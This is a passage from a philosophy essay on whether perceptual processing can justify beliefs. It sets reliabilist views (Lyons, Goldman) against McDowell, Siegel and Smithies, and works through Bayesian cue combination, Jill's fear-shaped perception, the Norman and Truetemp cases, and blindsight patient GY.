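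This avoids the division that is fatal to Beebe's account. Whether a belief is true has no influence on how the visual system arrives at it, so truth is not a parameter. The same goes for the day of the week and the presence of maples. The numerologist's belief also correctly counts as unjustified, because dividing notches by six is a poor general method for identifying trees, even if it works for this leaf.

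To assess the dusk belief, Lyons would start with the algorithm that estimates depth. He says the visual system obtains separate estimates from several cues, some of which need both eyes, and takes a weighted sum. The parameters include the weights and the contrast of the images, which falls at dusk. In the most detailed version of the theory, the dim light is not itself a parameter, because it is outside the woman. It matters only through its effects on the information that reaches her. If the cup is white and the jug black, the dim light may make very little difference at a distance of one metre, and her belief may be nearly as justified as it was at noon. If both are grey, her belief may be much less justified. The figures of 95% and 70% are both wrong for this belief because they average over too many other ways of seeing.

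Nobody yet knows the right figure. Lyons admits that we would need to know much more psychology to find it, but points out that we can often compare two beliefs without that knowledge. For example, we can be fairly confident that lower contrast makes the estimate of depth less reliable and the belief less justified.

Contrast also varies continuously, so the woman's visual system may never again be in exactly the same state, which threatens to bring back the type with a single member. Lyons says we could group nearby values together by some general method. He also argues that a process's reliability does not have to be its actual track record. A coin that lands heads on its only toss is not necessarily biased. In the same way, we can ask how often the woman's process would yield truths if it ran many more times. This second answer is better, but it depends on where and when we imagine the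 process running. Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate problem, on which reliabilists disagree. Frise (2017) argues in *The reliability problem for reliabilism* that reliabilists also usually fail to say over what period we should measure a process's performance, and that every plausible choice leads to implausible results.

Conee and Feldman's boiling water example also applies here. Lyons accepts that neuroscience and chemistry classify the same events in other, equally real ways, and he chooses psychology because of what he wants to explain. That seems reasonable for a theory of belief, as long as he doesn't change sciences from case to case.

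Someone may identify birds by a single method that works well for most species but consistently gets a few wrong. Lyons's theory has the surprising consequence that all her identifications are equally justified, including those of the species she gets wrong. Some reliabilists disagree. Lyons defends this result with the case of someone who multiplies by adding. She gets 2 × 2 right, but surely isn't justified in her answer, because the method is bad in general.

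Hallucinations are more controversial. If something stimulated the woman's eyes exactly as a cup and a jug would, the same process would follow, and her belief would be as justified as if they were there. So a reliabilist would agree with Burge rather than McDowell about the woman at the stereoscope. But Macbeth's hallucination of a dagger came from terror and guilt rather than from light, presumably by a much less reliable algorithm. Lyons concludes that Macbeth is not justified in believing that there is a dagger in front of him, however real it looks. Most epistemologists would say that he is. Lyons was at first appalled by his conclusion and considered giving up the theory.

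### Must justification be the believer's reason?

McDowell would probably object that this explains why the woman's beliefs tend to be true but not what reason she has for any of them. An account of cue weights and retinal contrast might reassure an engineer, but the woman cannot offer it in defence of her belief. McDowell can accept it as an explanation of what enables her to see and still deny that it justifies her belief.

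Goldman answers that a justification does not have to be something the believer possesses. Something must justify her belief, but it may be facts that she could not state and has never thought about. Durán, in *Beyond Transparency*, proposes a similarly externalist account of what justifies people in believing the results of algorithms. Goldman's best example is forgotten evidence. Someone learns a fact from an excellent source and remembers it for years after forgetting the source. She may have nothing to say if asked to justify her belief, but it would be odd to conclude that it lost its justification when she forgot the source. McDowell could reply that "I remember it" is a reason. Goldman could then ask how that reason could justify her belief unless memory is generally reliable.

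The disagreement is sharper over reasoning. Lyons imagines someone who tests arguments by spending a few tenths of a second trying to picture a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If she finds none, she accepts the conclusion. Suppose this method is reliable but occasionally lets through an invalid argument, such as "If the jug leaked, the table is wet; the table is wet; so the jug leaked." On Lyons's theory, the reasoner's belief that the jug leaked is as justified as any belief she reaches by the same method from a valid argument. The logical relation between premises and conclusion makes no difference in the individual case, because it does not affect how the method runs.

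McDowell would see this as close to a refutation, because the theory ignores the relation that makes the premises reasons for the conclusion. Lyons accepts the result because he thinks it is good luck when a bad method yields a valid conclusion and bad luck when a good method yields an invalid one. His comparison with justified false beliefs has some force, since we do not usually blame a careful person for a rare slip. But a slip in reasoning differs from an unlucky perception, because the thinker already has everything she needs to notice it. If she is equally justified in the valid and the invalid conclusion, "justified" must mean something like "competently formed", and McDowell can reply that he was asking about something else.

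Goldman recognised that reliabilists cannot leave out the thinker's reasons altogether. He imagines a man whose parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. The man ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are in fact reliable. Goldman thinks that he is no longer justified. So he adds that a belief is justified only if the thinker had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. The man did have one, since he could have taken his parents' evidence into account. By the same condition, the woman loses her justification if a trustworthy friend tells her that she is looking into a stereoscope and she takes no notice.

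McDowell could ask why reasons can destroy justification if they aren't needed to create it. A reliabilist can answer that ignoring evidence is itself a bad way to maintain a belief. This answer is coherent, although Lyons notes that some philosophers doubt whether reliability can explain defeat at all. The answer also leaves open whether a reliable process is enough to justify a belief when the thinker has no evidence either way about where it comes from, as in the well-known cases of unexplained clairvoyance.

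Reliabilists can also cite Michael Bishop's argument that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem. He argues that people sometimes defend a belief by citing the reliability of the way they formed it, and that they, like reliabilists, then have to choose how to describe it. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that the problem is specific to process reliabilism. Bishop's argument may not apply directly to McDowell, since a woman who says "I can see that it's nearer" is not citing the reliability of anything.

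But the dusk belief is awkward for McDowell as well. On his view, if she sees that the cup is nearer, her warrant guarantees that it is. As the light fades, she will at some point be guessing, even if she guesses correctly. To say when a correct judgement stops being a successful exercise of her ability to see, he has to say whether the relevant ability is to see depth, to see depth at dusk, or to see depth with this much contrast. He might rightly reply that such abilities have vague limits, but Goldman says the same about reliability.

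## Unconscious perceptual inference: processing can itself be rational or irrational

Reliabilists judge the computation of depth by how often it leads to true beliefs. Some philosophers would rather judge perceptual processing the way we judge reasoning, by asking whether its starting points were reasonable and whether they supported the result. That makes sense only if the processing is inference, or similar enough for the same standards to apply. Psychologists have called it inference since the nineteenth century, but they usually didn't mean that it could make anyone more or less reasonable.

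### From Helmholtz to Bayes

An image on the retina could come from a doll nearby or a person far away. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz concluded that the brain resolves such ambiguities by unconscious inference. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) introduces this theory of perception with a story from Helmholtz's early childhood, when he saw people high on a church tower and asked his mother to reach up and get him the dolls. Helmholtz compared the inference to a syllogism in which the major premise is a mass of past experience, the minor premise is the present sensation, and the conclusion is only probable.

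Helmholtz attributed these "intellectual processes" to the perceiver. According to the philosopher David Hamlyn, Helmholtz distinguished only between sensation and intellect. On that division, whatever sensation could not explain had to be the perceiver's own thinking. Someone who also recognises subpersonal processing can accept Helmholtz's evidence but deny that the perceiver inferred anything.

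Later psychologists replaced the syllogism with probability theory. Suppose the woman at the table looks at a raised bar while holding it between finger and thumb. Sight gives its height as 55 mm and touch gives 51 mm. Both estimates are noisy, with a variance (the average squared error) of 1 mm² for sight and 3 mm² for touch. Let us also assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that no height was more likely than any other beforehand. By Bayes's rule, the probability of each possible height S is then proportional to the product of the two bell curves, which is greatest where

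(S − 55)/1 + (S − 51)/3 = 0, so S = 54 mm

We get the same answer by weighting each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance. The reciprocals are 1 and 1/3, so sight gets a weight of 0.75 and touch 0.25:

0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 51 = 54 mm

variance = (1 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75 mm²

The combined estimate is more precise than the estimate from either sense alone. A simple average of the two single-sense estimates, 53 mm, would have a variance of 1 mm², which is no better than sight alone. Ernst (2006) also points out that the perceiver can use one estimate when the other is missing.

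Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four observers, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, wore stereo glasses and looked into a mirror, where a pattern of dots appeared as a raised bar about 55 mm high. Under the mirror, where the observer could not see her hand, two motorised devices pushed back against her thumb and index finger as a solid bar would. She was presented with two bars, one after the other, for one second each, and said which was taller. The experimenters varied how reliable sight was by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels of this noise.

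They first measured each sense by itself, taking as the threshold the difference in height that observers judged correctly 84% of the time. For touch this was about 8.5% of the bar's height, or 4.7 mm. For sight it was 4% without noise and 20% with the most noise. Variance is proportional to the square of the threshold, so the model predicts how much weight observers should give to sight when they use both senses:

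without noise: 0.085² ÷ (0.04² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.82

with the most noise: 0.085² ÷ (0.2² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.15

Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights of one bar differ by up to 6 mm. As the noise increased, observers' reported height moved from the seen height towards the felt height, about as far as the model predicted. Their precision when using both senses was also close to the prediction. None of them noticed that the two heights differed. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so their nervous systems must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was present.

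Ernst and Banks tested only four observers, and they suspected that people might disregard one sense if the senses conflicted by much more than the 11% they used. But within those limits, the observers' judgements were close to what a statistician would have recommended. The process is not only reliable but also gives each piece of evidence roughly the weight it deserves. It is a further question whether this makes the observers themselves rational.

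### When fear shapes what someone sees

Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, his face is blank, but her suspicion makes it look angry to her, and she becomes more certain that he is. In her book *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), the American philosopher Susanna Siegel asks whether Jill should believe her eyes. Many epistemologists would say yes, because they regard experiences as unjustified justifiers, which support beliefs but are neither justified nor unjustified themselves. Siegel argues that an experience can itself be irrational. She explains in *(Ir)rational perception* (2017) that a person can infer an experience from her earlier mental states, and the experience can then lose some of its power to justify beliefs. She adds that such inferences reflect well or badly on the person who makes them, unlike what psychologists usually call "inference".

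In *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel calls the property that varies "epistemic charge". It covers both how much an experience can support beliefs and how it reflects on the rationality of the person who has it. Someone who opens the fridge and sees a jar of mustard has an experience with the normal amount, and it gives her good reason to believe the mustard is there. Jill's experience has less. An inference can go wrong because its inputs are unjustified or because they don't support its conclusion, and Siegel thinks the process that leads to an experience can go wrong in the same ways.

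Siegel does not use numbers, but Bayes's rule shows how bad inputs can spoil a faultless calculation. Say that Jack has this blank stare 20% of the time when he is angry and 80% of the time when he is calm. An observer who is 10% confident that he is angry before seeing his face should end up at

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

Jill is already 90% confident, so the same calculation gives

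(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If Jill's visual system settles on the most probable interpretation, Jack will look angry to her. The arithmetic is correct, but her initial 90% confidence that he was angry came from fear rather than evidence. The stare should have reduced that confidence to 69%. Instead, because his face looks angry to her, she treats that experience as new evidence and becomes more confident, in effect counting her suspicion twice.

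Siegel doesn't think we should blame Jill. Someone can do her best at a logic puzzle and still reason badly, even though she isn't to blame. Like McDowell, Siegel separates having an excuse from having a good reason, but she applies the distinction to an experience, which McDowell would normally count as a reason.

The question has practical consequences. Siegel, in *Epistemic Charge*, describes a defendant who attacks a man because the object in the man's hand looks to him like a gun. In American law, he can plead self-defence only if his belief that he was in danger was reasonable, and jurors must ask what a reasonable person would have believed in his circumstances. If those circumstances include how the object looked to him, his belief may seem reasonable. But suppose it looked like a gun only because he unconsciously presumed that men who look like this one are dangerous. Siegel thinks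 a reasonable person would not have made that presumption, and so would not have had the experience of seeing a gun.

A belief can affect what someone sees without being a premise in an inference. Jack Lyons describes a person who believes for bad reasons that there are snakes about, so she watches the ground and notices more of them. Siegel sees nothing wrong with that person's experiences. The belief made the person look down, but anyone who looked down for another reason, such as shyness, would have seen the same snakes.

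Siegel also denies that reliability could explain why experiences are rational or irrational. The height of a seedling is a reliable sign of how long it has been growing, but neither the seedling nor its height is rational. So reliability does not by itself make something open to rational assessment. But a reliabilist can start from things we already assess, such as beliefs, and use reliability to measure how good they are.

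Stokes makes a more serious objection in a review with the same title as Siegel's book, *The Rationality of Perception*. Siegel describes how perception could work, but what Jill ought to believe depends on how human perception does work. Jack's face may still have looked blank to Jill, with her fear affecting only her judgement of it, and her belief would then be an ordinary case of jumping to a conclusion. Siegel suggests in *Inference and Experience* that memory colour could be a real case of inference to an experience. In experiments that Thorsten Hansen and colleagues published in 2006, people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey to them, and the colour they chose was slightly blue. Knowing that bananas are yellow had apparently made a grey one look yellowish. Some researchers think that this knowledge influenced only what people judged, and Siegel simply assumes in her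 book that it influenced what they saw. Until psychologists settle such questions, we can use her theory to work out what would follow if fear or prejudice changed how things look, but not how often this happens.

### What infants expect of a ball

*The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition* (Jenkin 2020) starts from evidence, found by Susan Carey, Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists, that human infants have innate systems for representing objects, agents and numbers, called core cognition. The system for objects responds to spatiotemporal cues, meaning information about where something is and how it moves, such as movement in a smooth arc. It represents whatever produces these cues as solid, bounded and likely to follow a continuous path. It resembles perception because it works automatically and is unaffected by what a person has learned, so it works the same way in a physicist as in a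 baby. But it also resembles thought, because its results feed directly into predictions and plans.

In a 2015 study, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-old infants a ball that seemed to pass through a wall and a truck that seemed to roll off a ledge without falling. The infants preferred exploring these objects to ones that had behaved normally. They also tended to bang the ball, as if to test whether it was solid, and to drop the truck.

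Jenkin argues that an infant represents a ball as solid for a reason. One state represents the ball as having certain spatiotemporal properties, and the system contains the rule that things with those properties are solid, which together imply that the ball is solid. When the infant sees the ball go through a wall, she responds sensibly to the conflicting information. Jenkin concludes that the representation of the ball can be justified or unjustified, as a belief can.

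The contents of two mental states can fit together without one state being based on the other. For example, a blow to the head could make someone believe something that her other beliefs happen to imply. Jenkin contrasts the object system with cases like this and with merely causal processes, such as the association that takes people from "crime" to "punishment". She thinks that an account in terms of reasons can explain why the system's transitions match relations of support so closely, and that a merely causal account cannot.

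This argument seems too quick. Animals that misjudged which things were solid would have bumped into them, so natural selection could have produced a system whose transitions match relations of support, whether or not any infant responds to the support as such. The infants' behaviour is good evidence that representing the ball as solid gives an infant a reason to test it, but weaker evidence that she had a reason for representing it as solid.

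The rule is also hard to classify. It is innate, so infants don't adopt it for a reason, and Jenkin leaves open whether it needs justification. *Baby Logic* treats core knowledge as a hinge, Wittgenstein's term for something people must take for granted before they can ask for reasons, and argues that it is neither knowledge nor ordinary justified belief.

Even if Jenkin is right about solidity, her argument does not automatically extend to the computation of depth. She denies that states of the retina represent anything, and she finds it unnatural to say that people know the rules by which the visual system first processes light. She says each perceptual system has to be examined separately. The woman at the table might therefore have reasons for representing the cup as solid but none for the first steps in computing that it is nearer.

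### An answer to Sellars's dilemma

Sellars's attack on the Given is often put as a dilemma. If a sensory state represents the world as being some way, it seems to need justification itself, so justification cannot start there. If it represents nothing, McDowell and Davidson argue, it cannot justify a belief. Gładziejewski (2017), in *The Evidence of the Senses*, tries to escape this dilemma with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions are wrong.

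According to this theory, the brain contains a generative model, which assigns a probability p(h, d) to each combination of a hypothesis h about the world and sensory data d. Applying Bayes's rule exactly would require the overall probability of the data, and there are far too many hypotheses for the brain to add up. So it starts with a guess q(h) about how probable each hypothesis is and adjusts the guess to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

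F = Σ q(h) log [q(h) ÷ p(h, d)]

F is lowest when the guess matches what Bayes's rule would give. The formula contains only the guess and the model, so the brain can get close to that result without already having it. According to the theory, it does this by reducing the difference between the input it predicts and the input it receives.

Gładziejewski, in *Perceptual justification in the Bayesian brain* (2021), accepts that perceptions represent the world and need justification, and says they get it from the inference that produced them. The raw sensory signals need no justification because they represent nothing, but their statistical structure comes from the world and limits which hypotheses the brain can keep. The senses can therefore have a foundational role without representing anything. This view combines coherentism with foundationalism, on which justification has a starting point,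 and Gładziejewski calls it "foundherentism", a term borrowed from Susan Haack. If this works, it is another way off McDowell's seesaw, and it does not require concepts in experience.

One difficulty is that Jill's 69% was correct only relative to the 90% she started with. Gładziejewski agrees that a perception is only as well justified as the model behind it, and he appeals to convergence to address this. With the numbers above, each independent look at Jack's blank face should divide the odds that he is angry by four. Jill starts at 9 to 1, so after four looks the odds should be 9 to 256, or about 3%, and her unreasonable starting point will hardly matter. But this works only if her model is right about how calm and angry people look. If she wrongly thinks that a blank stare is typical of angry people, every look will make her more confident that Jack is angry. Convergence also fails if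 she keeps using the fact that his face looks angry to her as her evidence.

The other difficulty is that a signal without content may limit what the brain concludes only in the way a wall limits where someone can walk. McDowell would call this another exculpation. Gładziejewski can reply that the limit is rational because the system treats the signal as Bayes's rule requires it to treat evidence. His answer to Sellars then depends on whether following that rule is enough to make a process rational.

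### Are these states too isolated?

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave the name "subdoxastic" to psychological states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs. One of his examples comes from experiments by the vision scientist Béla Julesz. When both eyes see the same 100 × 100 grid of random black and white dots, the pattern looks flat. If the experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one eye's copy, the patch seems to float in front of the rest or behind it. The viewer believes that the patch looks nearer or farther away but cannot say why.

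A state of her visual system might represent the shift as five seconds of arc. She could also come to believe that the shift is five seconds of arc, from an instrument or from someone she trusts, and could combine that belief with others to reach almost any conclusion. The visual state can lead directly only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about how near things look, and probably none of her beliefs can lead to it by inference. Stich therefore calls subdoxastic states like this one inferentially isolated. Unlike beliefs, they are also inaccessible to consciousness.

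We criticise a thinker for ignoring evidence, but a state that no evidence can affect seems more like a reflex. This looks like a reason to exempt such states from rational criticism, though Stich does not draw that conclusion. He thinks that inference may well extend to the earliest stages of vision, and he objects only to Gilbert Harman's further claim that stimulations of the retina are beliefs.

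Jenkin replies that a narrow basis is often what makes a belief unjustified. We can criticise someone who believes, because of one television channel, that global warming is a hoax, and who ignores scientific evidence that she accepts. But she could have used that evidence, whereas the object system could not have used anything else. Jenkin's other example is better. Some psychologists believe that people have a separate mental system for detecting cheats, which works without using their other beliefs. When it leads someone to judge that a sixteen-year-old drinking beer is breaking a rule, her judgement seems justified. Whether this system exists is disputed, but the example shows that an isolated process could produce something we can assess. The woman's belief that the cup is nearer could be like this, even if we cannot assess the state that registers 10.6 arcminutes.

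Isolation is also a matter of degree. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that even the beliefs people put into words are imperfectly integrated with one another. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later piece with the same title as Stich's, imagines a person who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds. She also believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that he is. It would be natural to say she is being unreasonable, which suggests that isolation alone does not exempt a state from criticism.

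If vision is completely isolated from belief and emotion, Jill's fear cannot make Jack's face look angry, and Siegel's theory has no such cases to apply to. If her fear does have this effect, vision is less isolated than the objection assumes. Jenkin's argument requires only that isolation is compatible with having reasons.

### Bayes's rule without a reasoner

Imagine a ring that slides along a smooth rod, with two springs pulling it towards the 55 mm and 51 mm marks. Each spring's pull is proportional to the ring's distance from its mark, and the first spring is three times as stiff. The ring comes to rest where

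3 × (S − 55) + (S − 51) = 0, so S = 54 mm

This is the equation for combining sight and touch, multiplied by three. The ring ends up exactly at the position given by Bayes's rule, but nobody has inferred anything. Ernst and Banks note that the nervous system may never calculate a variance. If some neurons respond most to particular seen heights and others to particular felt heights, multiplying the two patterns of activity gives the right answer automatically.

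Gładziejewski replies that matching the output of Bayes's rule is not enough for inference. A table listing the right answer for every input would match it too. He requires the process to reach its answer from a prior probability and the probability of the data on each hypothesis, both of which the brain's model encodes. This excludes the table. It may also exclude the springs, since their stiffness doesn't change when the light gets worse, whereas the observers' nervous systems changed the weights within a second. But an engineer could add a light sensor that loosens one spring at dusk, and it would be odd to say that the apparatus had begun to reason.

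Jenkin avoids part of this problem because she claims only that the object system's results rest on reasons, not that the system infers in any demanding sense. But she then has to distinguish resting on reasons from merely matching them, and the springs raise that problem again. Siegel says that inferring is a distinctive way in which a person responds to information, found in good and bad inferences but not in merely causal transitions, though she doesn't analyze it further. As Stokes explains, Siegel argues that a person can infer without identifying how her information supports her conclusion, as when someone judges that a stranger is kind but cannot say why. This removes one reason for denying that perception involves inference, but it gives us no test for the four observers with their fingers on the bar.

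The case for rational assessment is stronger for Jill than for those observers. Her suspicion is her own, and it was already unreasonable before it affected what she saw. The weights that the observers' nervous systems gave to sight and touch were not opinions that any of them held. We can say that those systems worked well, as Burge and Goldman would, without crediting anyone with good reasoning. McDowell thinks such processing has only "as if" content, but even he could accept much of what Siegel says about Jill, because the fault lies in her fear, which belongs to the personal level, and the processing only transmits its effects. But Jill doesn't know that her fear is affecting what she sees. To her, Jack simply looks angry, and some philosophers think this is enough to justify her in believing that he is.

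## Must the thinker be aware of what justifies a belief?

James Pryor's view in "The Skeptic and the Dogmatist" (2000) implies that Jill may trust how Jack's face looks to her. Pryor thinks that if someone has an experience as of hands in front of her, the way the experience presents them justifies her in believing that they are there, unless she has a defeater. A reliabilist, by contrast, can say that a process may justify a belief even if nothing looks or feels any particular way to the believer. Epistemologists have tested that claim mostly with thought experiments about two imaginary men.

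### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his power makes him believe that the President is in New York, which is true. BonJour thinks it is unreasonable of Norman to believe this, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that he is right. Norman has no grounds for assuming that he is clairvoyant, and if he doesn't assume it, he should wonder why he trusts a conviction with no apparent source.

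In an example from Keith Lehrer (1990), a surgeon puts a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without his knowledge. It reliably makes him think of the correct temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks whether these thoughts are correct. When he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, Lehrer says that Truetemp does not know that it is.

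If BonJour is right, a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief, even when the believer has no evidence against it. Lehrer's verdict is about knowledge, so a reliabilist about justification could accept it and say that knowledge requires something more. Neither verdict explains what the two men lack. Sellars would say that they don't know their own reliability, and McDowell that they have no reason they could give. But the woman at the table knows as little about binocular disparity as Norman does about clairvoyance, so ignorance of the mechanism can't be the whole problem. She also has a visual experience and an ability that developed in the normal way.

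Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has a defeater, because an adult in his position ought to reason that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed some sign of it by now. This is plausible for most adults, but BonJour could avoid the reply by describing a Norman whose power began this morning. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds the existing reliabilist replies unsuccessful and proposes another kind of defeat, which depends on how a properly functioning mind would treat such a belief.

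Lyons had tried a different reply in his book *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009). He says a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs only if it comes from a suitable cognitive system, one that innate constraints and learning have shaped together. Truetemp's implant is not such a system, and nothing in BonJour's story implies that Norman's power is one. In *Against Inferential Reliabilism* (2014), Graham rejects this solution and thinks the origins of a capacity should matter even more than Lyons allows.

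This kind of reply has some intuitive support. If clairvoyance were as ordinary in some species as echolocation is in bats, its members' clairvoyant beliefs would seem much less odd, though they might know nothing about the origin of their power. If origin makes the difference, Norman lacks something he would not have to be aware of, and his case does not support McDowell.

Like Truetemp, someone with a cochlear implant owes her beliefs to a device that a surgeon put in, yet she can surely know that the phone is ringing. To explain the difference, Lyons can say that she learned to hear with the implant. Someone who thinks justification depends on consciousness can say that she hears the phone, whereas Truetemp feels neither hot nor cold when his thoughts about the temperature occur to him.

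### How other people judge Truetemp

In 2008 Stacey Swain and colleagues reported that people's agreement with Lehrer's verdict, which philosophers often treat as obvious, depended on what they had just read. Students rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a man like Truetemp knew the temperature. Their ratings averaged 2.4 after they read a clear case of knowledge and 3.2 after they read about a lucky guess about a coin. Swain and colleagues concluded that such intuitions are poor evidence against reliabilism.

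Three larger experiments, with 2,921 participants who had no philosophy degree, mostly failed to reproduce this effect. In the largest, average agreement was between 3.5 and 3.6 whatever people had read first. But in one experiment, 39% of those who read the man's case by itself said that he knew, compared with 57% of those who read it after the coin case. A version that kept Lehrer's own words almost unchanged, however, showed no significant effect of order.

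The verdicts are more awkward for Lehrer. When people read only the version in his words, 61% said the man knew the temperature. That version describes the process as reliable, which may have influenced them, and people sometimes say "knows" when they mean little more than "gets it right". The experimenters also didn't ask whether the belief was justified, so we can't infer what people would say about Norman. Still, reliabilists don't have to treat Lehrer's verdict as common sense.

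### Blindsight

Blindsight comes closer than either story to a real case of reliable information without awareness. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips 2021) describes the most studied patient, GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, and he says he lost all vision to his right. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts. But when experimenters show him something moving on that side and make him choose between two possible directions, his answer is almost always correct in some conditions.

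In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tried to measure GY's awareness without asking him about it. He had to say whether a faint grating was present on a screen, then bet a small or large sum on his answer, which he won if he was right and lost if he was wrong. Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness* that he answered correctly on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. Phillips instead describes the 48% as the proportion of GY's decisions on which he bet optimally. When GY was aware of a stimulus, he bet high.

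His caution cost him money, because at 70% accuracy every extra £1 he staked would have won him 0.70 − 0.30 = £0.40 on average. He should have bet high every time, but this also makes the result harder to interpret. As Phillips points out, someone who knew only his overall success rate could have bet perfectly without any idea which answers were right, and someone who hated losing might have bet low on things he saw. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) reanalyses the bets and concludes that GY was partly aware of when he was correct.

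Phillips thinks that people with blindsight have severely degraded conscious vision and are very reluctant to call it seeing. Such reluctance could have a large effect on what they report. Suppose that a visual signal varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 when nothing is there and 1.5 when something is. A patient who says "I see it" only when the signal is above 3 will report about 7% of the stimuli. If she instead has to say in which of two intervals a stimulus appeared, she can use the same signal, pick the interval in which it was stronger, and be right about 86% of the time.

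GY's reports do change with the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth showed him bright spots and asked him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it for spots in his blind field. When they asked him instead to press it if he was "aware of something", he responded across large parts of that field. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight patients with similar damage, who all reported at least occasional vision or other sensations in response to stimuli in their blind fields.

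Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but doubt that this explains their performance. A vague sense that something happened does not tell a patient whether it moved left or right. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He bet high about equally often on each side, so a general fear of losing is an unlikely explanation. But his bets matched his accuracy less closely on the blind side. He seems to have known that he was doing well there without being able to tell on which trials.

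Phillips can reply that unfamiliar experiences make people more cautious about saying "I see it" on one side than on the other. The evidence does not settle whether GY discriminates without any relevant experience. Philosophers who use blindsight as an example usually stipulate that he does.

### Smithies: only conscious perception justifies

Declan Smithies makes that stipulation in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). He argues that perception justifies beliefs about the world only if it is conscious, and that it does so through its conscious character alone. It follows that Jill is justified in believing that Jack is angry, and the woman at the stereoscope in believing that the cup is nearer. Beliefs can justify other beliefs too, but Smithies counts a state as a belief only if it disposes the person to make a conscious judgement.

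Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, sets out Smithies's argument from blindsight, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People with blindsight do not form beliefs about the blind area directly from unconscious visual information. They withhold belief.
2. They are fully rational all the same.
3. If the information directly justified beliefs about the area, withholding them would be less than fully rational.
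4. So the information does not directly justify such beliefs.

The word "directly" matters because a patient who learns that her guesses are usually right can infer that her next one is probably right too. Smithies accepts that she would then have a justification. In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* he compares her position before she learns this to waking from an operation with a new device in her brain. When a doctor holds up some fingers behind the patient's head, the device enables her to guess the number. Smithies says she should not believe any answer until she learns that the device works.

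Miyazono objects that patients may withhold belief because they think they are blind on that side. That opinion would be a defeater, so their caution would be rational even if the information gave them some justification. Smithies replies by considering patients who have no such opinion. But the evidence for the first premise comes from actual patients, and without that opinion they might form beliefs readily.

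Smithies also discusses a person with "super-blindsight", who does readily form beliefs about what is on her blind side. She finds herself believing that there is an X there, with no experience of it and no knowledge of her reliability. Smithies thinks that her belief is irrational. This may be right, but her case is very like Norman's, and a reliabilist who wasn't persuaded by his case won't be persuaded by hers either. The neurological evidence no longer supports the argument here.

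Smithies's other argument, which doesn't depend on patients, starts from the claim that a conscious experience justifies beliefs about itself as well as about the world. The woman at the table can reflect that the cup looks nearer and that she has no reason for doubt, and conclude that she is justified in believing it is nearer. Unconscious information doesn't support such reflection. If it justified beliefs, someone could be justified in believing "There is an X there, and I have no justification for believing so", which Smithies thinks is impossible.

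A bad argument might lead a person into this combination, absurd as it sounds. Suppose an eminent philosopher persuades the woman, with an ingenious but unsound argument, that looking at things never justifies a belief. She still sees the cup. She may then have good reason to believe that it is nearer, and also good but misleading reason to believe that she has no such reason. Berger notes in *Consciousness and its place in epistemology* that some philosophers defend such conflicts as rational when a person has misleading evidence about what her evidence supports. If they are right, the apparent absurdity is not enough to establish Smithies's principle.

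### The case for unconscious justification

*Unconscious Perceptual Justification* (Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn, 2018) begins with a patient called P.S., whom John Marshall and Peter Halligan studied in the 1980s. Brain damage had left her unaware of the left side of what she looked at. They showed her pairs of pictures of a house, one of which had flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same and thought it silly to ask which she would rather live in. When they made her choose, she picked the house that wasn't burning about 75–80% of the time.

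Berger and his colleagues think the best explanation is that she unconsciously saw the flames and believed the house was on fire, and preferred the other house for that reason. If she had usually chosen the burning house, we would think her less reasonable. This is suggestive, but a preference can come from something simpler than a belief about fire, such as a dislike of the side of the picture with the flames. Phillips has also questioned whether she was unaware of the flames.

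Their other example resembles Dennett's presentiment. Someone on a train suddenly thinks that she is being watched, looks up and meets another passenger's eye. They argue that if she had unconsciously seen him looking at her, her thought was more reasonable than one caused by a bump on the head. McDowell denied that ordinary seeing is like this, but even if he is right, he still needs to account for her case. He would probably say that her thought has a good explanation but that she has no reason for it until she looks up.

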